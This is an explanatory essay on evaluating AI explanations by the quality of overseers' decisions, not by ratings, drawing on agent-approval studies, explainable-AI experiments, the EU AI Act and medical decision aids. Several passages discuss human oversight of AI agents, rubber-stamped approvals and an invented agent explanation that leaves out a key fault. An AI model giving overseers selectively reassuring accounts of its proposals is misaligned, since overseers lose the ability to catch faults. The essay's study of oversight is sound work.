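# Judging AI explanations by the decisions they produce, not by approval

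## What does it mean to judge an explanation by the decision it produces?

An overseer is a person with the authority to approve, change or stop what an AI system proposes or does. An explanation is what the overseer sees about why the system proposes something, beyond the proposal itself. People often judge an explanation by asking its readers whether they found it clear, satisfying or trustworthy. Judged instead by the decisions it produces, an explanation is good to the extent that people who see it decide better than they would have without it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) calls the average difference the behavioural value of the explanation.

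### Who oversees AI systems, and what they see

Overseers are usually experts in the task the AI system has taken over, since they can tell a right output from a wrong one. Sometimes they are people specially trained to spot AI failures. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, call oversight effective when such people can detect bad outputs and step in appropriately. They borrow four conditions from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues: the overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own conduct (which exhaustion can weaken, for instance) and the motivation to do the job properly. An explanation mostly affects the overseer's knowledge.

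People may have little time to check an AI model's work. Faas and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check the marks an AI model had given to 82 answers on students' tests, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often went through every test one by one, and found that approach ineffective and frustrating.

Software developers now do a great deal of oversight too, because many of them work with AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps by taking actions such as editing files or running commands. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's regulator for digital media, describes oversight ranging from a human reviewing every action to a human only watching and perhaps auditing afterwards. It recommends human approval at least for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual for that agent.

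The overseer often sees very little at that moment. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A prompt to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Some products do better. IMDA describes a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent that puts a plain-language explanation beside a complicated command. For a database backup, the explanation says what the agent will create and where, that the user will have to enter a password, and that the original database will not change.

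An overseer can usually approve a proposal, hold it back, or approve it with limits, such as letting Tencent's agent edit files for the current session only. IMDA also suggests letting people edit an agent's plan before it runs, and requiring a written reason for high-risk decisions. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, cared whether an action was allowed, whether it matched what they had asked for, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. A good explanation would presumably help with all of these questions.

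### An invented example

Suppose an AI agent proposes changes to the software of a live payment system, and one proposal in five has a serious fault. The overseer can approve each proposal at once, hold it for further checks, or approve a staged rollout, in which a small share of payments goes through the new code first.

One day the agent proposes a new rule for retrying card payments when a bank responds slowly. The overseer might see this explanation:

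> This change recovers payments that we currently lose when a bank responds slowly. All the automated tests passed, and the code follows a pattern the team already uses. It is ready to go live.

Or the overseer might see this one:

> Releasing the change now would start recovering lost payments today. Sending 5% of payments through the new code for a day would delay most of that gain but limit any damage. Holding the change would let the current losses continue. About one in five of this agent's proposals has had a serious fault. The tests did not cover a bank that takes the money but confirms late, in which case a customer might pay twice.

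Every factual statement in the confident version could be true, but it leaves out important information, and a reader can't notice the omission from the text alone. The second version gives the overseer a reason to choose the staged rollout and something specific to look for while it runs.

Which explanation is better depends on what overseers do with each of them over many proposals, sound and faulty. The second is longer, and a tired overseer may skim it. It may also frighten people into holding everything, which would needlessly delay the four proposals in five that are sound. When the change is sound, the reader of the confident version reaches the most useful decision faster.

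### Ratings, approval, understanding and decisions

An explanation can change how people rate it, whether they approve the proposal, what they understand, and how good their decision is. Improving one of these doesn't guarantee improving the others. An overseer can rate the confident explanation highly and approve the retry rule without noticing the late-confirmation problem, which exposes customers to double charges.

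Researchers measure all four, though often not in the same study. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) collects the measures used in studies of medical AI. Some studies asked participants whether a chart convinced them to accept or reject the system's recommendation, which is a rating. Others recorded adherence, meaning how far decisions followed the recommendation. One compared which factors people thought important before and after they read the explanation, and one counted how often explanations led participants to change to a right or a wrong decision. Only the last directly measures whether the explanation helped anyone decide. The before-and-after comparison can show that people's picture of the model changed, but that change could be for the worse.

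Approval is the easiest of the four to mistake for success. In the payment system, suppose 80 of 100 proposals are sound and 20 have serious faults. One overseer holds exactly the 20 faulty ones. Another holds 20 at random, and so on average stops 4 faulty proposals, delays 16 sound ones and lets 16 faulty ones into the live system. Both approve 80% of proposals, so they have the same reliance, the rate at which people follow an AI recommendation whether it is right or wrong. They differ in discrimination, which is how well people tell sound proposals from faulty ones. If a new explanation raises approval to 90%, all ten extra approvals are mistakes for the first overseer, while most are probably improvements for the second.

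Real approval figures have the same ambiguity. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, and it suspects that many click through by reflex. IMDA likewise treats a low rate of human overrides as a possible sign of rubber-stamping. But most of the Claude Code prompts probably concern harmless commands, which people ought to approve. Some developers also check an agent's work by watching its output and interrupting when needed, and *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that they review its approval requests less closely.

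Settling this requires cases where the right answer is known. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. This is a seeded fault, a known flaw that researchers place in a test proposal to see whether overseers find it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The figure may not carry over to an engineer guarding a real payment system, because the testers had little to lose and were not working on their own projects, and because Anthropic published the result in support of replacing most manual approvals with an automated check. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. The study also did not compare explanations. It does show that an approval rate can look healthy while people miss most of the problems they are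 there to catch.

A display can be judged the same way. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a study in which 80 volunteers made 960 decisions to approve or deny an agent's actions, with 20 people on each of four displays. Two of the displays contained identical facts, but one listed earlier events in chronological order and the other linked them to show the combined effect of the agent's actions. Any reliable difference between those two groups would come from how the facts were organised. The researchers measured decisions on unsafe and on legitimate requests separately from comprehension and confidence.

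A decision made under uncertainty is fairly judged by the odds and stakes the person could have known at the time, not by its outcome. An overseer who approves the retry rule without asking about late confirmations may be lucky, and no customer pays twice. Another who chooses a staged rollout for sensible reasons may still see it go wrong.

### Patient decision aids as a model

That point about bets comes from medicine, where researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that sets out the options in a medical choice, with their benefits, harms and odds, and helps patients work out what matters to them. *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids*, a 2013 review by Sepucha, Borkhoff and colleagues, defines decision quality by how well informed patients are and how closely the treatment they get matches their own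 goals and preferences. Adapted to overseers, decision quality is how well informed a choice is and how well it fits the goals it is meant to serve.

A patient considering surgery and a person overseeing an AI system are in fairly similar positions. Both must choose under uncertainty, the patient relying on a surgeon who knows far more and the overseer on an AI system that may have examined much more of the code. Either can come away reassured but badly informed. Medical researchers responded by developing measures that go beyond satisfaction, chiefly knowledge tests (factual questions with correct answers), values concordance (how well the option chosen matches the person's stated goals) and decisional conflict (how unsure, uninformed, unclear about their values or unsupported a person feels). Dozens of randomised trials with patients have used these measures. Applying them to overseers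 of AI is largely a proposal, and the two situations differ in ways that affect what can be borrowed from medicine.

Patients choose for themselves, so preferring a shorter life to enduring chemotherapy is a legitimate reason to refuse it. The payment overseer decides on behalf of customers and an employer, so the overseer's own taste for risk shouldn't determine the decision. For the overseer, values concordance has to mean agreement with goals that other people have set, and someone has to specify those goals.

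A patient may face a particular operation once, whereas a developer may answer dozens of prompts in a day, and attention declines with repetition. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more earlier prompts. An explanation that works in the morning may therefore have no effect by the afternoon. Repetition also lets researchers estimate one overseer's discrimination from many decisions, which they can't do from a single choice about surgery.

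Medical decision aids are meant for choices with two or more reasonable options, where, as Sepucha and colleagues put it, there is usually "not one clearly superior treatment". A study of overseers can often use a simpler test and score decisions as correct or incorrect. For example, a payment rule that charges people twice is faulty whatever anyone's values are. But some decisions still depend on priorities, such as whether a staged rollout is worth a day of lost payments.

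The overseer is probably in a harder position than the patient, because people can check a leaflet before any patient reads it, while an agent's explanation is typically new with each proposal. The system that wrote the proposal often wrote the explanation too. IMDA warns that even an agent's written chain of reasoning may not accurately describe why it acted.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for the systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that employers use in hiring or lenders in credit scoring. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be in a position, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

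- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop.

A companion provision, on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires organisations that use such systems to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

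These duties do not yet apply as of December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists by area, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had by then published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

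Article 14 might not apply to the invented payment agent. The examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page cover AI that serves as a safety component, such as a fire alarm controller in a cloud computing centre, and leave out tools that only improve a service's operations. Article 14 is more likely to apply to an AI system that marks students' exams.

Article 14 concerns overseers' understanding and their ability to act to prevent harm, which is closer to decision quality than to ratings. It does not require them to like an explanation or feel satisfied with it. It explicitly mentions automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal implications in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. But overseers who are aware of a bias may still fail to resist it, and Article 14 sets no test for awareness or resistance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight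 Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible checks, from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the payment overseer receives an explanation and has a stop button, but it would take an experiment to find out whether the explanation helps that person stop the fifth of proposals that are faulty.

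## Do people's ratings show whether an explanation helped them?

Researchers still commonly use ratings to evaluate explanations. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a language model wrote explanations of charts showing what influenced an AI system's output. Readers' perceived understanding rose by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and their perceived trust by 0.26, which the paper presents as evidence that such text makes the charts more usable. Many of the medical studies in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* also measured usefulness by asking participants. Relying on ratings would be reasonable if people made better decisions with the explanations they rated more highly. To test that, researchers have to measure both ratings and performance in the same people.

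Sometimes people's confidence and accuracy rise together. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions that required a judgement of trust, with and without a language model's explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. But if a model is mostly right, anything that makes people follow it more closely will raise both, so a better test includes plenty of cases where the model is wrong.

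### Two ways to explain a plate of food

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). People recruited online saw 24 photographs of food, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on each plate. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time. It explained its judgements with four example pictures that it treated as similar for half of the plates, and with a list of the ingredients it had recognised for the other half. Either kind of explanation could reveal a mistake. For example, the pictures beside a plate of churros with chocolate might show sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the ingredient list for a plate of apples and beets might include avocado and bacon.

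The researchers used these materials in two experiments. In one, 183 people learned the true fat content and predicted what the AI would answer. This is a proxy task, in which predicting the AI stands in for working with it. In the other, people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with explanations, 19 saw recommendations alone, and 18 had no AI.

| | Example pictures | Ingredient lists |
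|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's answer** | | |
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Making one's own decision** | | |
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Helpfulness of the AI (1–5) | 3.65 | 3.92 |
| Correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People predicting the AI's answers trusted it more when it showed example pictures, and 62% said they would rather work with that version. Among people making their own decisions, 65% trusted the ingredient lists more, 68% found them more helpful and 63% preferred them overall, but they caught fewer mistakes with the lists than with the pictures. Each question had only two possible answers, so the figures imply that people followed wrong advice 52% of the time with ingredient lists and 37% of the time with example pictures.

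A team that chose an explanation by its ratings on the real task would therefore have picked the one that let more errors through. Using ratings from the proxy task would have led the team to the better one, but only by luck, since people's predictions were equally accurate with both.

The failure was narrower than the paper's title may suggest, though. People who saw either kind of explanation trusted the AI more than people who saw only its recommendations (3.56 against 3.17) and answered more accurately (74% against 68%). So the ratings correctly favored giving an explanation over giving none, but they favored the wrong kind of explanation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds. The advantage of the example pictures would matter most where following bad advice does much more harm than rejecting good advice, as it might in the invented payment system. Buçinca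 and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

They also asked 11 people, mostly graduate students, to do the real task while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the example pictures, nine trusted them more and ten found them easier to understand, which matches the results of the proxy task rather than the real one. One participant took the similar pictures as a sign that the AI "had data backing it up". The researchers suspect that talking about the explanations made people attend to them more than they normally would. With so few people, the reversal could have other causes. But if the researchers are right, ratings depend on what people are doing when they give them. Colleagues studying explanations at a product demonstration may prefer a different one than overseers working through a queue of proposals.

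Ratings of language models' explanations have a similar problem. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), high school graduates judged an AI model's answers to hard science and mathematics problems. Half the answers were wrong. Participants rated arguments in favour of the answer as helpful 83% of the time. They rated reasoning traces, the text a model produces while working on a problem, as helpful only 56.5% of the time. But they judged the answers slightly more accurately with the traces (60.4% against 58.3%).

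Helpful ratings went with lower accuracy for one kind of explanation and higher accuracy for another. When people found a trace helpful, they were right 56% of the time, compared with 67% when they found it unhelpful. With explanations that argued both for and against the answer, they were right 64% of the time when they found the text helpful and 51% when they didn't. These gaps could be due to chance, since each kind of explanation had only 25 readers and about 200 judgements. People also gave their ratings after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion.

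### Explanations with no useful content

Another way to test ratings is to write deliberately empty explanations and see whether people rate them lower. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) did this with 189 people and an unfamiliar problem, choosing the age at which someone should claim Social Security, the US public pension, to receive the most over a lifetime. Participants practised on ten scenarios and saw the best answer after each. A third also got a useful explanation, such as that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to increase the monthly payments. Another third got an empty explanation that only restated the answer, such as that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. The rest got none. Everyone then worked through ten new scenarios without help, for a bonus.

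On the test, people missed the best age by an average of 2.5 years after seeing useful explanations, 3.1 years after empty ones, and 2.9 years after none. Yet people were equally satisfied with the AI agent whether its explanations were useful or empty. The researchers used a statistical test for equivalence, which gives stronger evidence than failing to find a difference. Results were inconclusive for more specific questions about whether the explanations had helped people understand the scenarios. A larger study might find that such questions can distinguish useful explanations from empty ones.

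Individuals' ratings did correlate with their performance. People who made smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice session (a correlation of −0.39 between satisfaction and error) and thought the explanations more helpful (−0.32). But they saw their errors and bonuses during the test and filled in the survey afterward, so they may simply have been rating how well they had done.

The same researchers ran an earlier experiment with chess puzzles, in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025). One empty explanation was "This move is the most advantageous", while a useful one was that the move attacked the king and a rook at once. People again scored higher on the test after useful explanations than after empty ones, but their ratings did not differ significantly. This evidence is weaker because only 70 people remained in the test data after the researchers removed unfinished,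 very slow and error-filled attempts.

Shymanski and colleagues expected empty explanations to please people more than no explanation, but neither experiment found that they did. The results suggest that people new to a subject have trouble telling a useful explanation from an empty one, but don't show that people welcome whatever explanation they are given.

### Where the nurses looked

Ratings and decisions can both fail to show a change in how people check an AI's suggestions. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), 16 hospital staff wore eye-tracking glasses while using a prototype that suggests changes to shift plans. Twelve were ward managers or their assistants, who draw up such plans, and four were nurses. Each person accepted or declined six suggestions with explanations and six without. The explanations were only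 a few words long, such as "reduction of overstaffing".

In interviews, 11 participants called the explanations meaningful and useful, and several said they felt more willing to act on the advice. But on average they accepted 4.5 of the six suggestions with explanations and 4.4 without, and their confidence was almost identical. With explanations, the median share of viewing time spent on the advice and its explanations rose from 19% to 24%, while the share spent on the shift plan, where a manager would see whether a suggested change makes sense, fell from 71% to 64%. Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that the explanation worked as a "reassurance cue" and partly replaced people's own checking.

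That is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. Extra text takes time to read, so the share of attention left for everything else tends to fall. The researchers found no reliable change in the absolute time people spent on the plan. They also didn't score the suggestions as right or wrong, so we don't know whether giving the plan a smaller share of attention did any harm. A good explanation could even legitimately reduce checking, because a manager would know which shift to look at.

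### Choosing not to know

People's choices may be more reliable than their opinions. If an explanation is valuable, people should ask for it or pay for it. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, tested this with real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. The 2,512 online participants (the number is from Rand, 2026, *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*) acted as loan officers. In each pair of applicants they compared, an AI had classified one as low risk and the other as high risk. Participants could choose whether to see the AI's prediction and, in many versions, whether to see an explanation of it.

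In the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants chose to see the prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. Some participants had a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others earned $1 if the loan was repaid. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper, reports that the repayment bonus increased avoidance of explanations by 8.8 percentage points, even though it made people keener to see predictions. The difference almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced race and gender. People who learned that race and gender had raised an applicant's predicted risk became more likely to divide the money equally, so participants who wanted the bonus had a reason to avoid the explanation.

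An overseer can face a similar conflict. For example, an overseer whose bonus depends on fast releases might prefer not to read that a bank can confirm a payment late. This is only an inference from Chan's research, which was about loans and discrimination.

A second experiment removed the conflict between money and fairness, and people still undervalued explanations. An AI labelled a borrower with a two-year gap in employment as high risk, and participants stated what they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate. This fact made the explanation more useful, because the label is probably too harsh if it was based on the gap, but the certificate matters much less if the label was based on something else. Yet the amount participants would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose by 23.7% only after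 a short tutorial explained this reasoning.

Low demand for an explanation is therefore weak evidence that it is worthless. Chan's participants undervalued explanations when they knew something the AI system didn't. This is especially troubling for oversight, because one reason to involve a person is that they may have such knowledge.

### Why people feel informed when they aren't

People's ratings may partly reflect how fluent an explanation is. When a human expert explains clearly why a solution works, listeners usually take this as evidence that the expert understands it. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) argues that language models can produce the same coherence and confident tone without the competence that people infer from them. People generally overestimate the accuracy of language models' answers, according to UC Irvine's (2025) summary of an experiment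 by its own researchers. The paper on that experiment, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), reports that longer explanations made readers more confident even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate.

People also misjudge their own understanding. One form of this is the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they know how a zip or a bicycle works until someone asks them to explain it in detail. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes an AI version from Chromik and colleagues. After reading explanations of an AI system, people felt they understood it but predicted its decisions in new cases poorly. Shymanski and colleagues note that people rated their own understanding lower after taking a test. Taking a test seems to partly correct the illusion, so it may matter whether researchers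 ask for ratings before or after one.

People's confidence can also depend on how an explanation looks. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, had 200 people study a program that sorted restaurant reviews into positive and negative, and then predict its output on new sentences. Some people saw each word's importance as a coloured highlight, and others saw it in a bar chart. Those who saw highlights felt better able to predict the program, but the format made no detectable difference to their predictions. Adding randomness to the program made people's predictions worse, but they didn't feel any less able to predict it.

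People can also feel that something helped them less than it did. Schuff and colleagues cite a classroom study by Deslauriers and colleagues, in which students learned more from active exercises than from lectures but felt that they had learned less, apparently because they took the extra effort as a sign of poor learning. Overseers might likewise give an explanation poor ratings because it makes them think hard, even when that effort is what helps them.

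Finally, people may stop checking an AI's answer because it comes with an explanation. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that this is why people accepted more of the AI's errors when they saw ingredient lists. People predicting the AI's answers had found the lists more mentally demanding, so people making their own decisions may have accepted the recommendation to avoid the effort. They may also have thought that an AI with a demanding explanation must be more competent. Nobody measured their effort on the real task, so this is a guess, although the nurses' eye movements are consistent with it.

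### What ratings are good for

Ratings are cheap to collect, and that is still largely a good reason to use them. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that experiments on realistic tasks take time and money, and recommend using ratings alongside performance measures. For short tasks with known answers, the saving is small. Their real task took ten minutes and paid $5 per person, compared with seven minutes and $2 for the proxy task. The saving is much larger when the participants are ward managers or senior engineers, and when someone must first work out which of the AI's proposals are sound.

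Opinions are also useful for finding problems of presentation. Participants complained about the shaded band that the nurse-scheduling prototype used to show the uncertainty of its forecasts, and only five of their 44 comments on the subject were positive. The complaints were justified, because people often thought a peak in the band marked the day of greatest uncertainty, when they should have looked at the band's width. Three participants hadn't noticed the written explanations of the advice. Researchers would have missed both problems if they had recorded only which suggestions people accepted.

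Specific questions may be more informative than general ones. In the restaurant-review study, people who felt better able to predict the program did predict it somewhat better once the researchers adjusted for trust and other factors. People who trusted it more predicted it worse. But without the adjustment, the correlation between feeling able to predict the program and predicting it correctly was only 0.05, so a developer would have learned almost nothing from the raw scores.

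These studies give little support to the plausible claim that ratings predict whether people will use a tool. Rollwagen and colleagues cite a scheduling system for 156 nurses, in which those who engaged more with the explanations were more satisfied, but this may be because satisfied users engage more. In their own study, people praised the explanations, but the amount of advice they accepted didn't change. Very low ratings are still worth investigating, because an explanation can't help overseers who dislike it enough to skip it. High ratings are much less informative, since wider use is a benefit only if the tool improves decisions. Testing that requires trials that compare decisions with and without the explanation. Ratings are an even weaker guide when developers train a model to win human approval.

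Explanations also serve purposes other than better decisions. Someone refused a bank loan has a claim to know why, even if the reason improves no one's choice. Other people also seem to expect decision-makers to look at explanations. Chan let third parties penalise participants who had a stake in repayment and followed biased recommendations. The penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender affected the recommendations.

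An affected person's preferences about explanations deserve some weight in their own right, and they vary with the outcome of the decision. When the decision was favourable, respondents in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) preferred a ranking of the important factors to an account of what would have changed the result, but they had no clear preference among formats when it was unfavourable.

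This argument holds up well against the evidence, but it supports giving explanations, not scoring them by satisfaction. An empty explanation might satisfy a refused applicant while giving them nothing to check or contest. Rollwagen and colleagues cite research in which explanations made a system seem fairer even when it was unfair. Judged by accountability, such explanations would fail even if people rated them highly.

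## How does medicine tell a good decision from a satisfied patient?

Patients can think highly of a doctor's explanations and still misunderstand their treatment. *Patients' Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer* (Weeks, Catalano and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 1,193 Americans who had chosen chemotherapy for lung or colorectal cancer that had spread. At that stage chemotherapy can prolong life by weeks or months and may ease symptoms, but it does not cure the disease. Interviewers asked patients how likely they had thought a cure was after talking with their doctors. Among those with lung cancer, 69% gave an answer other than "not at all likely", as did 81% of those with colorectal cancer.

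The patients also rated how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things understandably, gave as much information as the patients wanted, encouraged questions and treated them with respect. Among lung cancer patients who gave a perfect communication score of 100, 74% misunderstood the chance of a cure, compared with 61% of those who gave less than 80. For colorectal cancer the figures were 85% and 72%. After adjusting for other differences between patients, the odds of a misunderstanding were 1.9 times as high with a perfect score (95% confidence interval 1.33 to 2.72). Even "a little likely" and "don't know" counted as misunderstandings, but the results were similar when only "very likely" did.

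Weeks and colleagues suspect that patients see more optimistic doctors as better communicators, and warn that honest oncologists may get lower ratings. They couldn't confirm this because they didn't record the conversations. Hopeful patients may both rate their doctors generously and expect a cure. Some patients may have known that a cure was unlikely but not wanted to say so to an interviewer. In any case, a high rating didn't show that a patient understood the treatment.

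The misunderstanding could easily change a decision. Weeks and colleagues cite earlier research in which patients with advanced cancer would accept toxic treatment for even a 1% chance of a cure, but would refuse it if it offered a substantial gain in life expectancy and no chance of a cure. Having more control over the decision didn't seem to prevent the misunderstanding, since patients who said they had made the choice themselves were not significantly better informed than those who had left it to their doctor.

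Patients' sense of being informed is still somewhat useful. *Perceived versus actual understanding of combination therapies and biomarker-driven treatment* (2026) reports a survey of 1,446 European cancer patients, in which those who felt informed were somewhat more likely to have heard about treatment options. But of the 985 people who answered both questions, 26% felt adequately informed and said their oncologist had never discussed combining treatments. These figures depend on patients' memories, and a combination may not have suited all of them, so this is weaker evidence than a test of knowledge would be.

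### Separating the process from the choice

Patients' choices alone may not show whether a patient decision aid is good. Stacey and Volk (2021) report in *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration* that by 2003 there was evidence that fewer patients had hysterectomies or surgery for herniated discs when they knew about the alternatives. But an aid could also reduce surgery by exaggerating its risks, and some people worried that developers would use aids to spread biased information. Researchers set up the IPDAS Collaboration that year to agree on standards, and more than 100 researchers, clinicians, patients and policy makers from 14 countries helped write the first set.

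The standards that emerged separate the quality of the decision-making process from the quality of the choice. The first two columns below follow Sepucha and colleagues, who count realistic expectations as part of being informed. The last column is an extrapolation to the invented payment system.

| Element | What it means for a patient | A possible counterpart for the payment overseer |
|---|---|---|
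| **Process** | | |
| Recognising the decision | Realising that there is a choice to make | Noticing that approving the retry rule is more than a routine click |
| Feeling informed | Feeling that one understands the options, benefits and risks | Feeling sure what the rule does and what the alternatives are |
| Being clear about goals | Knowing what matters most | Knowing how the company weighs lost payments against double charges |
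| Discussing goals | Raising goals and concerns with a clinician | Raising concerns with the payments team |
| Being involved | Taking part in the decision | Having a real say before the release |
| **Choice** | | |
| Knowledge | Answering factual questions correctly | Knowing that the tests didn't cover late confirmations |
| Realistic expectations | Having roughly the right odds in mind | Knowing that one proposal in five has a serious fault |
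| Fit with values | Choosing the option that best matches one's goals | Choosing the release plan that best serves the goals others have set |

Patients can report whether they feel informed, but researchers must test their knowledge against facts to find out whether they are informed. *Providing information about options in patient decision aids* calls such tests the "gold standard" for measuring comprehension.

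In medicine, the process matters ethically even when it doesn't improve the choice, because patients have a claim to take part in decisions about their own bodies. An overseer has no similar claim over other people's payments, so for overseers most of the process elements matter mainly if they lead to better decisions. In 2013, Sepucha and colleagues listed as an open question whether these elements lead to better decisions for patients.

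Recognising that there is a decision to make may matter more for overseers than for patients. Someone facing surgery usually knows it is serious, whereas a developer may approve a dangerous command by reflex. Medicine has little experience of measuring this recognition. Across 86 trials, Sepucha and colleagues found it measured 13 times, compared with 55 times for feeling informed.

Researchers still disagree about whether a patient's knowledge is part of the quality of a decision or part of the process of making it. The main review of decision aids counted it as part of quality in 2017 but as part of the process in its 2024 edition. One argument for the change is that a well-informed patient can still go along with a doctor's preference, and an uninformed one can choose the right option by luck. An early IPDAS chapter noted that some definitions of decision quality also require the patient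 to receive the chosen treatment.

### A decision as a bet

Neither half of the standard includes whether the patient got better. Sepucha and colleagues argue that using one measure for everyone, such as survival, would penalise people who knowingly accepted a shorter life to avoid severe side effects. They also regard these choices as bets, which should be judged by "the odds, not the outcome".

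Suppose a 55-year-old man with chest pain is considering a bypass operation. It would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation itself. Even if that gain applies only to patients who survive the operation, he can expect an average of 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years with it, compared with 10 without it. For most people that is a good bet, and it would still have been a good bet if the patient died from the operation. But a man who badly wants to attend his daughter's wedding next month might sensibly wait.

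Many people let the outcome affect how they judge a decision. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave this case (without the wedding) to 692 people online, telling some that the operation had succeeded and others that it had failed. People rated the decision to operate at about 1.8 on a scale from −3 to 3 when the operation succeeded. When it failed, they rated it 0.9 if the patient had made the decision and 0.45 if the physician had. Even those who said that outcomes shouldn't count rated the decision lower after a failure. They were probably a minority, because the average answer on whether to take the outcome into account was above 4 on a five-point scale.

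The majority sometimes has a point, because an outcome can reveal something the decision-maker should have found out. *Prediction and Explanation in a Postmodern World* limits a fair assessment to the information the person had "or failed to obtain", and to how they used it. An overseer who never asked what the tests covered can't defend approving the retry rule by saying they didn't know about late confirmations.

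Outcomes also become more informative as decisions accumulate. One double charge is weak evidence about an overseer's skill. But if 30 of an overseer's last 100 approvals caused trouble, compared with 5 in 100 for colleagues who handled similar proposals, the overseer is probably bad at spotting faults. So the case against judging by outcomes is weaker for overseers than for patients, at least where everyone agrees on what counts as a fault.

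Outcome bias also affects when researchers should question patients. Sepucha and colleagues describe a proposal to assess how patients decide before and immediately after they use a decision aid, because a bad result can distort how they remember making the choice. Other researchers want to measure regret later, because people keep reinterpreting a decision after they make it.

### What more than 200 trials found

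The largest body of evidence is in *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* (2024), a systematic review from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical research. It covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 adults, who faced 71 different decisions about treatment or screening. Its search ran to March 2022. Not every trial measured every outcome.

| Outcome | Effect of decision aids, compared with usual care (95% confidence interval) | Trials | Certainty |
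|---|---|---|---|
| Fit between informed values and choice | 1.75 times as likely (1.44 to 2.13) | 21 | Moderate |
| Knowledge | 11.9 points higher out of 100 (10.6 to 13.2) | 107 | High |
| Accurate risk perceptions | 1.94 times as likely (1.61 to 2.34) | 25 | High |
| Feeling uninformed | 10.0 points lower out of 100 (7.7 to 12.3) | 58 | High |
| Feeling unclear about values | 7.9 points lower out of 100 (6.0 to 9.7) | 55 | High |
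| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely (0.59 to 0.88) | 21 | High |
| Regret about the decision | No significant difference | 22 | High |

We can't tell from the ratios how many patients ended up well informed. For example, a ratio of 1.94 could mean that the share of patients with accurate risk perceptions rose from 20% to 39%, or from 40% to 78%.

Cochrane has only moderate confidence in the result on values because only about one in ten trials reported data on it. Medicine therefore has the least evidence on the outcome that comes closest to showing that patients decided better. Sepucha and colleagues were also concerned that most trials reporting this outcome in an earlier edition used a composite measure that included knowledge and feeling clear about values. An apparent improvement in fit might therefore only have repeated the findings on knowledge and decisional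 conflict. Certainty has grown since the previous edition, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Légaré and colleagues, 2017), which had only ten trials on the question and rated the evidence as low quality.

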